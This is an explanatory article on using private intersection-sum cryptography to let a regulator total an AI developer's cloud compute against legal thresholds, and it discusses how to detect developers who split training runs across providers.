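# Private intersection-sum for totalling one AI developer's compute across cloud providers

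## Why one developer's compute may have to be added up across clouds

Private intersection-sum is a cryptographic protocol for two parties who each hold a list that they do not want to show the other. Both lists contain identifiers, such as email addresses or company registration numbers, and one list also has a number attached to each identifier. The parties learn how many identifiers appear on both lists and the sum of the numbers attached to them, but not which identifiers matched. Google built the protocol to measure advertising. An advertising company knows who saw an advertisement and a shop knows how much each customer spent, so the two can use the protocol to total the spending of people who saw the advertisement without exchanging customer records.

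The same operation might be useful in AI governance. AI developers often rent computing power ("compute") from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of it. If a developer rents from several providers, none of them sees the total, and none wants to show the others its customer list. A querier (a regulator or other appointed body) could enter the developer's identifiers into the protocol, and each provider could enter its accounts and the compute each account used. Whether this is worth the effort depends on what the law counts and whether a simpler arrangement would work.

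### What a provider knows about its customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how customers usually rent compute. The provider owns the data center and runs the network, while the customer runs its own software on nodes, which are single computers that may each hold several AI chips. Providers bill on-demand nodes in units of seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in units of days to months. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), the largest orders go through sales teams because they run to tens of millions of dollars and because chips are scarce enough that customers must ask for thousands of them in advance.

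An account is the record a provider uses to give a customer access and bill them. One developer may hold several, for example for different teams or subsidiaries. An account's usage figure is the compute it used in a given period, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run. Billing records already contain most of the information needed to estimate this figure. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of peak speed the customer is likely to have reached. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Providers can refine the estimate by measuring chip activity or power draw, and none of this requires looking at the customer's code or data.

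Heim and colleagues rate the hardware a customer ordered and the hours it ran as very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify. A determined customer can fake much of the identifying information, which includes names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. A provider can therefore be more certain of how much compute an account used than of who is behind it. However, no major provider publishes exactly how it meters and invoices usage. Two providers could assume different shares of peak speed for identical work, so anyone adding their figures would need a common rule.

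### What the law counts

The EU has the lowest current legal compute threshold. *Article 51* of its AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so is classed as having systemic risk, once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The statute, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds to the original training run "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and also adds later computing to the original run, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The governor signed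 the current version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host other firms' models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

These definitions count compute regardless of where the chips are, so a developer that trains a model at one cloud provider and then runs reinforcement learning on it at another has to add the two amounts. The developer is responsible for adding them, and outsiders have little to check its total against. California's legislature evidently saw this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with an aim toward ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". In Europe, the *Collection of External Scientific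 Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published, treats verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as a challenge. It distinguishes compute estimates based on hardware from those based on a model's parameters. A cloud provider can make hardware-based estimates.

The US government began to seek such information from cloud providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told them to report foreign customers who trained large models of potential use to malicious actors. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to carry this out. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) lists what a report on a training run would contain, including the customer's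 name and address, means of payment, email addresses and IP addresses.

The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA's entry on the rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), is based on a copy from March 2025 and lists it as proposed and not enacted. Lu was still calling it a draft in fall 2025. Even a final rule like this would have left out American developers, since it covered only foreign customers.

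### How a total can go unseen

A developer may use several cloud providers without trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues noted in early 2024 that Anthropic had partnerships with both AWS and Google Cloud. Scarcity is probably reason enough to use more than one provider, since a developer that must queue for thousands of chips at one can also queue at another.

The same arrangement could also hide a large training run. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the report, which banks call structuring. Egan and Heim propose a comparable duty for cloud providers, who would identify any customer that crosses a compute threshold and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer uses 24,000 H100s for 90 days at each of three providers. On the estimate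 above, the developer reaches 120% of the threshold overall but only 40% at each provider, so none of the providers gets a warning.

Heim and colleagues doubt that developers of the most advanced models could stay under a compute threshold by splitting a training run across providers. They argue that each new generation tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers with enough capacity. That reasoning holds for a run so far over the threshold, but a developer only slightly over it would need just two providers. The argument also weakens whenever lawmakers leave a threshold unchanged while providers grow.

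In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) set out a method for catching split training runs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers can verify who their customers are and log the size, speed and network traffic of each job. They also assume that providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central regulator. Finally, they assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

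The method takes each customer's jobs separately and first discards those below set levels of total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines. For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a floor of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so that the parts of a split run are not discarded. Then, for each period when the customer was active, the method adds up the jobs that ran one after another, and also those that ran at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. It flags the customer for inspection if a sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations over three years requires an average of about 10¹⁸ per second, so the speed test can flag a customer long before the total reaches the threshold.

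Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through cases and did not run it on providers' records. They concede that it fails if developers learn to train a model in separate pieces that exchange almost no data. The experiments they cite on training with little communication, from 2023 and 2024, used four servers of eight chips each, far below frontier scale.

The assumption about sharing matters most here. Seferis and Fist consider sharing technically easy, and suggest protecting privacy by exchanging customer identifiers instead of legal names. But each customer's identifier has to be the same at every provider, so a provider that receives the list can see which of its own customers also rent from a rival, and how much. A protocol that reveals only a total would avoid this, but it could do only the adding-up and could not supply the timing and traffic data that the rest of the method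 depends on.

### The case for a private protocol

The argument for using such a protocol has five premises:

1. The developer's total compute matters to someone outside the company.
2. The total is spread over several providers.
3. The providers' customer lists must stay confidential.
4. Each provider can recognize the same developer among its accounts.
5. The output reveals little beyond the total.

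Providers may not be able to recognise the same developer across clouds, because customers can falsify their details. The protocol's output is also in question, because it includes the number of matches as well as the sum. Resolving these doubts requires a closer look at identifiers and the protocol. The evidence so far is relevant to the other premises.

The total matters because the statutes count all the compute that went into a model. But a provider's records show everything the developer rented, including compute for failed experiments and for running finished models for users. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes perhaps two to four times as much compute as the training itself. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper bound on any single job. A total above the threshold would only be a reason to ask questions, while a total below it would clear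 the developer if it covered the whole training period and every source of chips.

The gap between the rented total and the legal total depends on counting rules that lawmakers have not settled. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want the count to include everything a project spends on the way to the final system. They give the widely quoted $6 million budget of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of a narrow count, because it leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another model from which V3 partly learned. They would also treat companies in formal partnership as a single developer. Rules like these would bring the two totals closer, but they would still not match, because Casper and colleagues exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, and a cloud bill does not separate safety testing from other work.

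The evidence that developers spread compute over several providers is weaker. Anthropic's two partnerships show that it happens, but not how any one model's training was divided, and there are good reasons to keep the main run in one place. Egan and Heim observe that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections to scattered machines. Splitting work across providers is more plausible for successive stages, since a developer can move a partly trained model between stages without a fast link. A sum over cloud customers would also miss compute that nobody rents, such as the data centers Google builds for its own AI products, unless the owner had to enter its internal use as if it were another customer. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should extend to internal use in this way.

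The need for confidentiality is the weakest part of the argument. Providers do have reason to keep customer information from each other, because they compete for the same few large customers. Egan and Heim also warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, though they find some hope in the antitrust agencies' statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity threats. But providers would not have to tell each other anything if each reported its large customers to a regulator in confidence and the regulator calculated the total. Banks have long reported to the government in this way, and the Commerce Department's draft rule would have required cloud providers to do much the same for foreign customers. California already has a confidential channel for a related purpose. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office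 of Emergency Services, where only staff with a specific need may read them, and the summaries are exempt from the public records law. The US Constitution is also unlikely to prevent such reporting. Lu concludes that records of compute purchases and usage probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, because providers keep them for routine business purposes. A regulator with these reports could also apply all of Seferis and Fist's method, which is not possible with only a total.

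Where one trusted authority has legal power over all the relevant providers, this objection holds, and confidential reporting is the better tool. The objection is weaker in three situations. The first is when no such authority exists, as was the case in the United States when Lu wrote. The second is when the providers, the developer and the regulator are in different countries, because few governments would want a foreign agency to keep records of who rents compute from whom. Heim and colleagues describe how little trust there is: Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, the US government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

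If providers report only customers above some threshold, a developer with many accounts below it stays invisible to the regulator. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those accounts would also give the regulator the names of many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A private protocol could include every account without revealing those names.

None of the cloud oversight proposals discussed here applies private intersection-sum to cloud compute. Heim and colleagues call for a secure, privacy-preserving exchange between providers but leave its design open. Seferis and Fist rely on shared identifiers. Egan and Heim come closest. In a single sentence, they recommend private set intersection, a related protocol that finds the items two lists have in common and reveals nothing else about the lists except their sizes. Applying intersection-sum to cloud compute has to combine usage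 figures that can already be drawn from billing records with a protocol that Google designed for counting sales.

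## What an intersection-sum computes, and which question it answers

Private intersection-sum takes two lists and returns two numbers. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, give the formal definition along with an account of how Google has used the protocol. Party 1 holds a set of identifiers, V. Party 2 holds a set of pairs (w, t), in which w is an identifier and t is a positive whole number. The outputs are:

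- C, the number of pairs whose identifier w is also in V
- S, the sum of t over those pairs

Both parties learn the count C, but only party 2, which supplied the numbers, learns the sum S. Each also learns how long the other's list is. As long as both follow the protocol, neither learns which identifiers matched.

The documentation for *Private Join and Compute*, Google's open-source version, gives an example. One party holds the names Sam, Ada, Ruby and Brendan. The other holds Ruby with the number 10, Ada with 30, Alexander with 5 and Mika with 35. Ada and Ruby are on both lists, so the count is 2 and the sum of their numbers is 40.

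With cloud compute, the querier would be party 1 and the provider would be party 2. The standard version would give the sum to the provider, but the querier needs it and the provider should not have it. A provider that knew the count and the sum could search its own records for, say, three accounts that add up to 44, and might discover whom the querier was asking about. Cloud compute would need the "reverse" version that Ion and colleagues also describe, in which party 1 gets the sum and both parties still get the count.

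### A developer with accounts at two providers

Suppose a developer has three accounts at provider A, two at provider B and none at provider C. The table gives their usage in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California and New York is 100 units.

| Provider | Usage of each account | Matches | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 12, 2 | 3 | 44 |
| B | 40, 18 | 2 | 58 |
| C | none | 0 | 0 |
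| Total | | 5 | 102 |

Each provider sees a customer well below the threshold, but the developer's total is above it. To compute the total, the querier runs the protocol with each provider in turn, entering the identifiers of all five accounts, and adds the three sums. The querier therefore learns the subtotals of 44 and 58 as well as the total. Hiding the subtotals would take an extra step.

A single intersection-sum over the three providers' customer lists would count none of the developer's 102 units. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines an intersection-sum for any number of parties, which adds up the values attached to identifiers that appear in every party's set. The developer is not a customer of provider C, so it is not in the intersection. Including the querier's list as a fourth set would not help, because the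 developer would still be missing from C's list. Adding more providers can only make the problem worse, since an extra list can remove identifiers from an intersection but never add any.

Leaving out provider C would not be a reliable fix either, because providers A and B would have to hold the developer under the same identifier, such as a company registration number. If they match on billing emails and the developer uses a different address for each account, the intersection of their lists is empty too. The querier avoids this problem by comparing its own list with each provider's separately, because its list can include every identifier it knows for the developer.

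### Related functions

Several other functions have similar names and different outputs. The next table applies them to the example.

| Function | What the querier learns |
|---|---|
| Private set intersection (PSI) | Which three of its identifiers are at provider A |
| PSI-cardinality | That three of them are |
| Intersection-sum, reverse version | That three match, with a sum of 44 |
| Inner product, with all weights set to 1 | The sum of 44 |
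| Secure sum over A, B and C | The total of 102 |

Plain PSI suits cases where one party needs to know which items match. Google's *Helping organizations do more without collecting more data* (2019) gives the example of Password Checkup, a browser extension that uses PSI to compare a person's login with more than 4 billion credentials known to be unsafe. If a querier ran PSI with a cloud provider, it would learn where the developer has accounts but not how much compute the developer used, and it would learn even less from PSI-cardinality.

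The inner-product version, from *Private Join and Compute from PIR with Default* (Lepoint, Patel and Trieu, 2021), is easy to confuse with the original because Google calls both Private Join and Compute. Both parties attach a number to each identifier, and the output is the sum, over the matching identifiers, of one party's number multiplied by the other's. *PIR-with-Default and Applications*, a set of slides on this work by Lepoint, Patel and colleagues, suggests a use in advertising. The advertising company gives each person a weight that falls with the time since they saw the advertisement, and the merchant enters what each person spent. The result gives the advertisement more credit for spending that soon followed it.

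*Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025) shows that the inner product is an ordinary intersection-sum if every number on one side is 1, and the count of matches if every number on both sides is 1.

The inner-product version might suit cloud compute better than the original does. It gives the result to the party with the shorter list and hides the number of matches. It also works efficiently when one list is much longer than the other, as when a querier has five identifiers and a provider has millions of accounts. Its weights could also let the querier count, for example, half the compute of a joint venture that the developer half owns. *Communication-Efficient Inner Product Private Join and Compute with Cardinality* (Chida, Hamada and colleagues, 2022) describes a later variant that adds the number of matches back to the output.

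In an ordinary secure sum, each party enters one number and the protocol reveals only the total, without any matching. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a proposal for markets in AI data, combines participants' answers this way without revealing any single answer. In the example, the querier would openly give the developer's identifiers to all three providers. Each would add up the compute on the accounts it found and enter 44, 58 or 0, and the protocol would reveal the total, 102.

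This is simpler than an intersection-sum, and it hides the subtotals from the querier. But every provider learns whom the querier is asking about, even provider C, which has no dealings with the developer. The reason to use an intersection-sum instead is to keep the querier's list private, which matters if the inquiry is meant to be secret or if a provider competes with the developer. Google, for instance, rents compute to Anthropic and also builds its own models. If a regulator only wants to check a total that the developer has publicly declared, there is little to hide from the providers and a secure sum is enough.

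### Why the sum hides a shopper but not a developer

In Google's original use of the protocol, the advertising company is party 1 and the merchant is party 2. Ion and colleagues report that each pair of companies typically runs the protocol about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 items on each side per run.

The sum protects individual shoppers because it covers so many of them. If 5,000 people match and spent $200,000 in total, the merchant can work out an average of $40 but learns almost nothing about whether any one customer saw the advertisement. The advertising company learns only the count, and even if the merchant shared the sum, the company would learn almost nothing about what any one person spent. Ion and colleagues note that this protection depends on having no outliers, since one enormous purchase could be visible in the total. They suggest removing outliers, rounding the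 figures or adding random noise to the output. Google also warns that the identifiers behind the sum are easier to guess when there are very few matches, and suggests stopping the run if the count is too low.

A query about one developer has the opposite effect. All three matches at provider A belong to the same customer, so the sum of 44 is that customer's confidential usage. If only one account matched, the sum would be that account's exact figure. The querier cannot hide the developer's usage by adding other companies' identifiers, because the sum would then no longer be the developer's total. The safeguards used in advertising also work poorly here. Removing outliers would remove the largest users of compute, which are the customers the laws are about, and even a minimum count of ten would block the query in the example.

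An intersection-sum on cloud accounts therefore protects the provider's other customers, whose names and usage stay hidden, but does not protect the developer from the querier. It also keeps the querier's list from the provider and hides which of the developer's identifiers matched. In advertising, much of the privacy comes from the size of the group, but here the developer has to rely on rules about who may query and how often. Frequency matters because a party can work out individual records by combining the results of many permitted queries, as Falzon and Tang show.

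The need for a protocol like this is also less clear for cloud compute than for advertising. Ion and colleagues list the features that made advertising a good fit: the measurement was valuable to the business, both sides had strong reasons to keep their data private, and alternatives such as a trusted third party carried risks that the companies might not accept. Efficient methods also existed for the underlying problem, and nobody needed the answer in real time. Compute totals share these last two features, since the matching problem is the same and training a large model takes months. But compute may have an acceptable alternative, because a regulator that collects confidential reports is a trusted third party.

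### Three questions about the total

Someone who wants to add up compute across providers could be asking any of three questions:

1. How much compute did one named developer use?
2. How much compute did all the customers that two providers share use between them?
3. Did any customer use more than the threshold?

To compare them, suppose the three providers have two more customers and all record each company's single registration number. Usage is again in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

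| Customer | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 44 | 58 | 0 | 102 |
| Second company | 70 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Third company | 0 | 35 | 30 | 65 |

The basic function answers the question about a named developer. The querier enters the developer's identifiers, gets a sum from each provider and adds them to get 102. It has to know in advance which developer to ask about and which identifiers to enter. This would suit a regulator that wants to check a developer's declared figure or follow up a tip.

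The question about shared customers is the closest to the advertising use, and the providers could answer it without a querier. Provider A enters its customers' identifiers and provider B enters usage figures, which gives 78 for the two customers they share. They then swap roles and get 114, for a combined total of 192. But the total would also be 192 if the developer and the second company had used 96 each, and neither would then have passed the threshold. With thousands of shared customers, the providers could infer even less from the total about any one of them.

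Such a total could still be useful as a statistic, though it would not help anyone enforce a threshold. There is little public evidence on how often AI developers spread their work over several clouds, and two providers could use the protocol to measure how many large customers they share and how much compute those customers use.

Searching for any customer over the threshold requires a different calculation, which adds up each customer's usage at A, B and C, compares the total with 100, and reveals only the customers that exceed 100. In the example, the output would be the developer's name and nothing about the other two companies. Intersection-sum cannot do this, because it adds the figures for all the matching identifiers and returns one total for the whole group. Its encryption allows addition, but does not by itself allow a comparison with a threshold. The search also needs the union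 of the customer lists, not their intersection, because it has to include customers who are at only some of the providers.

Other cryptographic protocols can do more of this. Dong and colleagues describe one that keeps the union hidden and passes it to a further computation. Falzon and Tang mention others that join tables and group their rows.

A querier could try to get around the problem by asking about every developer it knows. Ion and colleagues describe a variant in which party 1 divides its list into groups and gets a separate count and sum for each, using roughly the same resources as a single run. They had age groups and regions in mind, but each group could be a developer. The querier would then learn the total of every company on its list, including those far below the threshold. It would also miss any company it had not thought of, such as a shell company that a developer had set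 up to rent compute unnoticed.

These two questions correspond to different worries about developers. The total for a named developer is the right one to compute when the worry is that a known developer has miscounted or understated its compute. Finding someone who is splitting a training run to avoid detection requires a search, such as the method of Seferis and Fist, which uses records that providers share openly.

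### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

The example assumes that each provider can enter a usage figure in FLOP. In practice, what is readily available is chip-hours and types of chips, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. The European Union's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, from the European Commission (2025), include a hardware-based approach that puts the conversion into a formula:

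compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that peak the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the formula to the training of those models. The largest took 87,842 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Its training therefore used 7.12 × 10²³ FLOP if U is 1, and proportionally less at a realistic value of U.

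The formula also converts a legal threshold into chip-hours. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.

The assumed speed is reasonable for Nvidia's H100. Its peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% utilization for training Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. Multiplying the two gives 3.8–4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

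Other estimates for the same chip differ a good deal. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines in which 370,000 H100-hours count as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 57 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same amount would take 60,000 H100s 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. A provider could therefore report very different usage figures from the same billing records, depending on whose assumptions it followed.

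Such differences could easily affect whether a developer appears to exceed the threshold. Suppose provider A assumes its customers reach 40% of peak speed, and provider B assumes 30% for the same kind of work. The developer's usage at B then falls from 58 to 43.5, and its total from 102 to 87.5, below the threshold. The protocol would add these figures correctly, but nobody would notice the inconsistency because the individual entries stay hidden.

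Chip types add to the difficulty, since different chips do different amounts of work in an hour. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which reports training runs on three supercomputers, gives their processors' peak speeds as 989, 312 and 191.5 trillion FLOP per second. It also finds that advertised peaks are almost never achievable. In a simple test that multiplied large matrices, the second processor reached 90% of its peak and the third only 65%. Assuming the same utilization for all chips would therefore overstate the work done on some of them.

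Providers could measure utilization instead of assuming it, but they would have to agree on what to measure. Standard monitoring tools define "GPU utilization" as the share of time in which a chip was running any program. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that this measures activity over time, not how efficiently the chip computes. A chip can be busy all day while working far below its peak speed, so a provider that used this figure for U would overstate its customers' compute. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) offers a more suitable measure. It combines a counter in Nvidia's chips, which records how active their matrix-multiplication units are, with the chip's clock speed to estimate U across a whole fleet without changing customers' software.

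It may be simpler for the querier to do the conversion instead of the providers. Ion and colleagues describe a variant in which each identifier carries several numbers and the protocol adds up each kind separately. Providers could enter chip-hours for each type of chip, and the querier could convert the sums. The querier would learn which chips the developer rented, which is more than it needs. But every provider's hours would be converted at the same rates, and the querier could correct a rate later without running the protocol again.

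If providers enter FLOP, they also have to agree on a unit, because the protocol adds whole numbers. Google's deployment assumes that every number, including the final sum, fits in 32 bits, which allows values up to about 4.3 billion. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is far above that limit. Units of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit, but many small accounts would round down to zero, and a developer could exploit this by opening more small accounts. With units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the threshold becomes 100 million, and the smallest amount that counts is about 42 minutes of work on one H100.

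Even with common rules, a total this close to the threshold would not settle whether the developer had crossed it. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% in estimates of training compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. With an error of up to that size in either direction, the developer's true figure could be anywhere from about 71 to 133.

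## How the protocol works, step by step

### Why hashed names are not enough

An obvious way to compare two lists without sharing the names is to hash them. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same name always gives the same string, and nobody can calculate the name from the string. The querier could hash the developer's identifiers and send the results to provider A, which would look for the same strings among its own hashed accounts. Advertisers already do something similar. Google's *User-provided data matching* requires them to hash customers' email addresses, phone numbers and names before uploading them.

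However, anyone can hash a guess. Few companies could plausibly train a large model, so provider A could hash the name and registration number of each one and see which hashes appear on the querier's list. An ordinary computer could hash even a national company register with several million entries in seconds. Longer and more obscure texts can also be guessed. On November 29, 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper on cryptography. Somebody had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

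Adding a secret string to each name before hashing it would stop outsiders from guessing the names, but the querier and the provider could still guess them, because both need the string for their hashes to match.

Seferis and Fist suggest shared customer identifiers. If these were random numbers, nobody could guess them, but each provider would still recognize its own customers by them. The numbers would also stay the same across reports, so a single leak would identify a customer in every past and future report. A better disguise would change with each run and require both parties to apply it.

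### Masking with two secret exponents

Ion and colleagues get such a disguise by having each party choose a secret exponent. They built on Meadows's 1986 matchmaking protocol, which let two parties compare private information this way. In 1999 Huberman, Franklin and Hogg added shuffling, so the parties could count their matches without learning which items matched. Google then attached encrypted numbers to the items and added them up.

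An example with small numbers shows how the masking works. Suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, and the hash function turns the developer's registration number into 2. The querier's secret exponent is 3 and the provider's is 5.

- If the querier goes first, 2³ = 8. The provider then computes 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16.
- If the provider goes first, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The querier then computes 9³ = 729, which also leaves 16.

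The order makes no difference because both calculations amount to 2¹⁵. An identifier that hashes to 3 ends up as 12 in either order. The parties can therefore compare identifiers that carry both masks. If two doubly masked values are equal, the identifiers are equal, but neither party can produce a doubly masked value without the other's help.

The provider can no longer confirm a guess from a single value, as it could with a plain hash. Suppose it receives the masked value 8 and suspects that the identifier behind it hashes to 2. An exponent of 3 turns 2 into 8, but an exponent of 10 turns 3 into 8, so the provider can't tell whether the hash was 2 or 3. If it had a second value masked with the same exponent, it could work out which exponent fits its first guess and check whether that exponent also fits the second value.

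With numbers this small, the check takes moments. The real protocol replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve, which support the same kind of arithmetic but allow about 10⁷⁷ possible exponents. Finding the exponent from a value and its masked form is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method can solve it on ordinary computers for a curve of this size.

Google's deployment turns an identifier into a point on the curve by applying the standard hash function SHA-256 repeatedly until the output is a valid point. The parties also agree on a new random string for each run and put it in front of every identifier before hashing. Because the string and the exponents are new each time, the same company looks different in every run, whereas a fixed pseudonym would stay the same.

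### The three rounds

The usage figures need another kind of protection, because the querier has to add them without reading them. Google's deployment used Paillier encryption, which is additively homomorphic. The provider's public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a figure m, the provider picks a random number r and computes

c = (1 + n)^m × r^n, keeping the remainder after division by n².

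Multiplying two such ciphertexts adds the exponents of (1 + n), so the product is an encryption of the sum of the two figures. Only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Because r is random, two encryptions of the same figure look different, so nobody can test a guess by encrypting it and comparing the ciphertexts.

In the running example, the querier is party 1 and holds five identifiers, three of which belong to accounts at provider A. Provider A is party 2. Before they start, each chooses a secret exponent, and the provider sends the querier its public key. The protocol then has three rounds:

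1. The querier hashes its five identifiers, raises each to its secret exponent, shuffles the results and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider raises these five values to its own exponent, shuffles them and sends them back. It also hashes the identifier of every account it holds, raises each to its exponent, attaches the account's encrypted usage figure, and sends all these pairs in shuffled order.
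3. The querier raises the identifiers in the provider's pairs to its own exponent, so that both lists now carry both masks. It finds three values in common and multiplies the ciphertexts attached to them, which gives an encryption of 30 + 12 + 2 = 44. It sends this to the provider, which decrypts it.

The shuffles prevent the order of items from revealing information. If the provider returned the querier's five values in their original order, the querier could see which of its identifiers had matched. If the provider listed its accounts by opening date, the querier could tell roughly how old the matching accounts were.

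To protect itself, the querier also mixes fresh randomness into the encrypted sum before sending it to the provider. Otherwise the provider, which created all the ciphertexts, could multiply them in different combinations until it found the product that came back.

| | Querier | Provider A |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Its own identifiers under both masks; the provider's accounts under the provider's mask, with encrypted usage | Five masked identifiers; one encrypted sum |
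| Can read | Length of the provider's list; the count of 3 | Length of the querier's list; the sum of 44 |

### What the two security theorems state

Ion and colleagues prove one theorem about each party. Both proofs rely on an imaginary program called a simulator, which is given only the party's own list and a few permitted facts. If the simulator can fake all the messages the party receives, and no efficient test can tell the fakes from the real ones, then the party can learn nothing from the real messages beyond the permitted facts.

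Party 1 may learn only the length of party 2's list and the number of matches. The simulator replaces the masked identifiers with random points on the curve, with the correct number of matches, and replaces every usage figure with an encryption of zero. The proof swaps the real identifiers for random points one at a time. Anyone who could detect a swap could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Party 2 may learn only the length of party 1's list and the sum.

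The second theorem does not include the number of matches, although the protocol's formal definition gives that number to both parties. The provider cannot learn from the three rounds that three accounts matched, so the querier would have to send the count separately. Google's open-source version does report the count to the party with the values.

Both theorems assume semi-honest parties, who follow every step but may try to learn what they can from the data they receive. Google warns in the documentation for the open-source version that a participant who breaks the rules might learn exactly which identifiers matched. The theorems also don't cover what someone can infer from the outputs. This is a problem for cloud compute once the provider sees the sum, because it can look for accounts whose compute adds up to that total.

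Provider A might have only a hundred accounts large enough to matter. The querier sent five identifiers, so at most five accounts matched. A hundred accounts form about 79 million groups of five or fewer, and a computer can quickly check the sum of each. If the provider records usage to eight digits, few wrong groups will add up to exactly the right total, and a group whose accounts share a company name or billing address will stand out.

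### Giving the sum to the querier

In Ion and colleagues' reverse variant, the provider does the comparing, and the querier hides the usage figures from it with random numbers:

1. The provider sends its masked identifiers and encrypted usage figures in shuffled order.
2. The querier adds its own mask to every identifier and a different random number to every encrypted figure. It shuffles the pairs, sends them back, and keeps a record of which random number went where. It also sends its own five identifiers under its mask.
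3. The provider adds its mask to those five and compares the lists. It decrypts the figures for the three matches, each of which now includes a random number, and adds them up. It sends the total to the querier, along with the positions of the matches.

The querier subtracts the three random numbers and is left with 44. The provider learns that three accounts matched, but not which ones or how much they used. The provider can stop before sending the total if it thinks the count is too small.

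This variant requires the querier to process and return the provider's entire list. It also rules out packing multiple figures into each ciphertext (Google's deployment packed 65), so long lists take more resources to process.

A simpler change would hide only the final sum. Party 1 would add a mask to the sum and remove it after party 2 has decrypted the result. Ion and colleagues suggest this in one sentence about another of their protocols, but they do not work it out for the three-round protocol. The version below is an inference from how the encryption works. It is not a published design and has no published security proof.

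The first two rounds stay the same. At the end of the third, the querier holds an encryption of 44. It chooses a random number, adds it to the encrypted sum, and sends the result to the provider. The provider decrypts it and returns the plaintext. The querier then subtracts the random number to get 44.

Suppose the encryption works with numbers from 0 to 999 and wraps around to 0 after that. If the sum is 44 and the querier adds the random number 731, the provider sees 775. If the random number is 990, the provider sees 34, because 1,034 wraps around to 34. As long as the querier picks from the whole range with equal probability, every result is equally likely whatever the sum is, so the provider learns nothing about the sum. A random number between 1 and 10 would not be enough, because a result of 50 would show that the sum was between 40 and 49.

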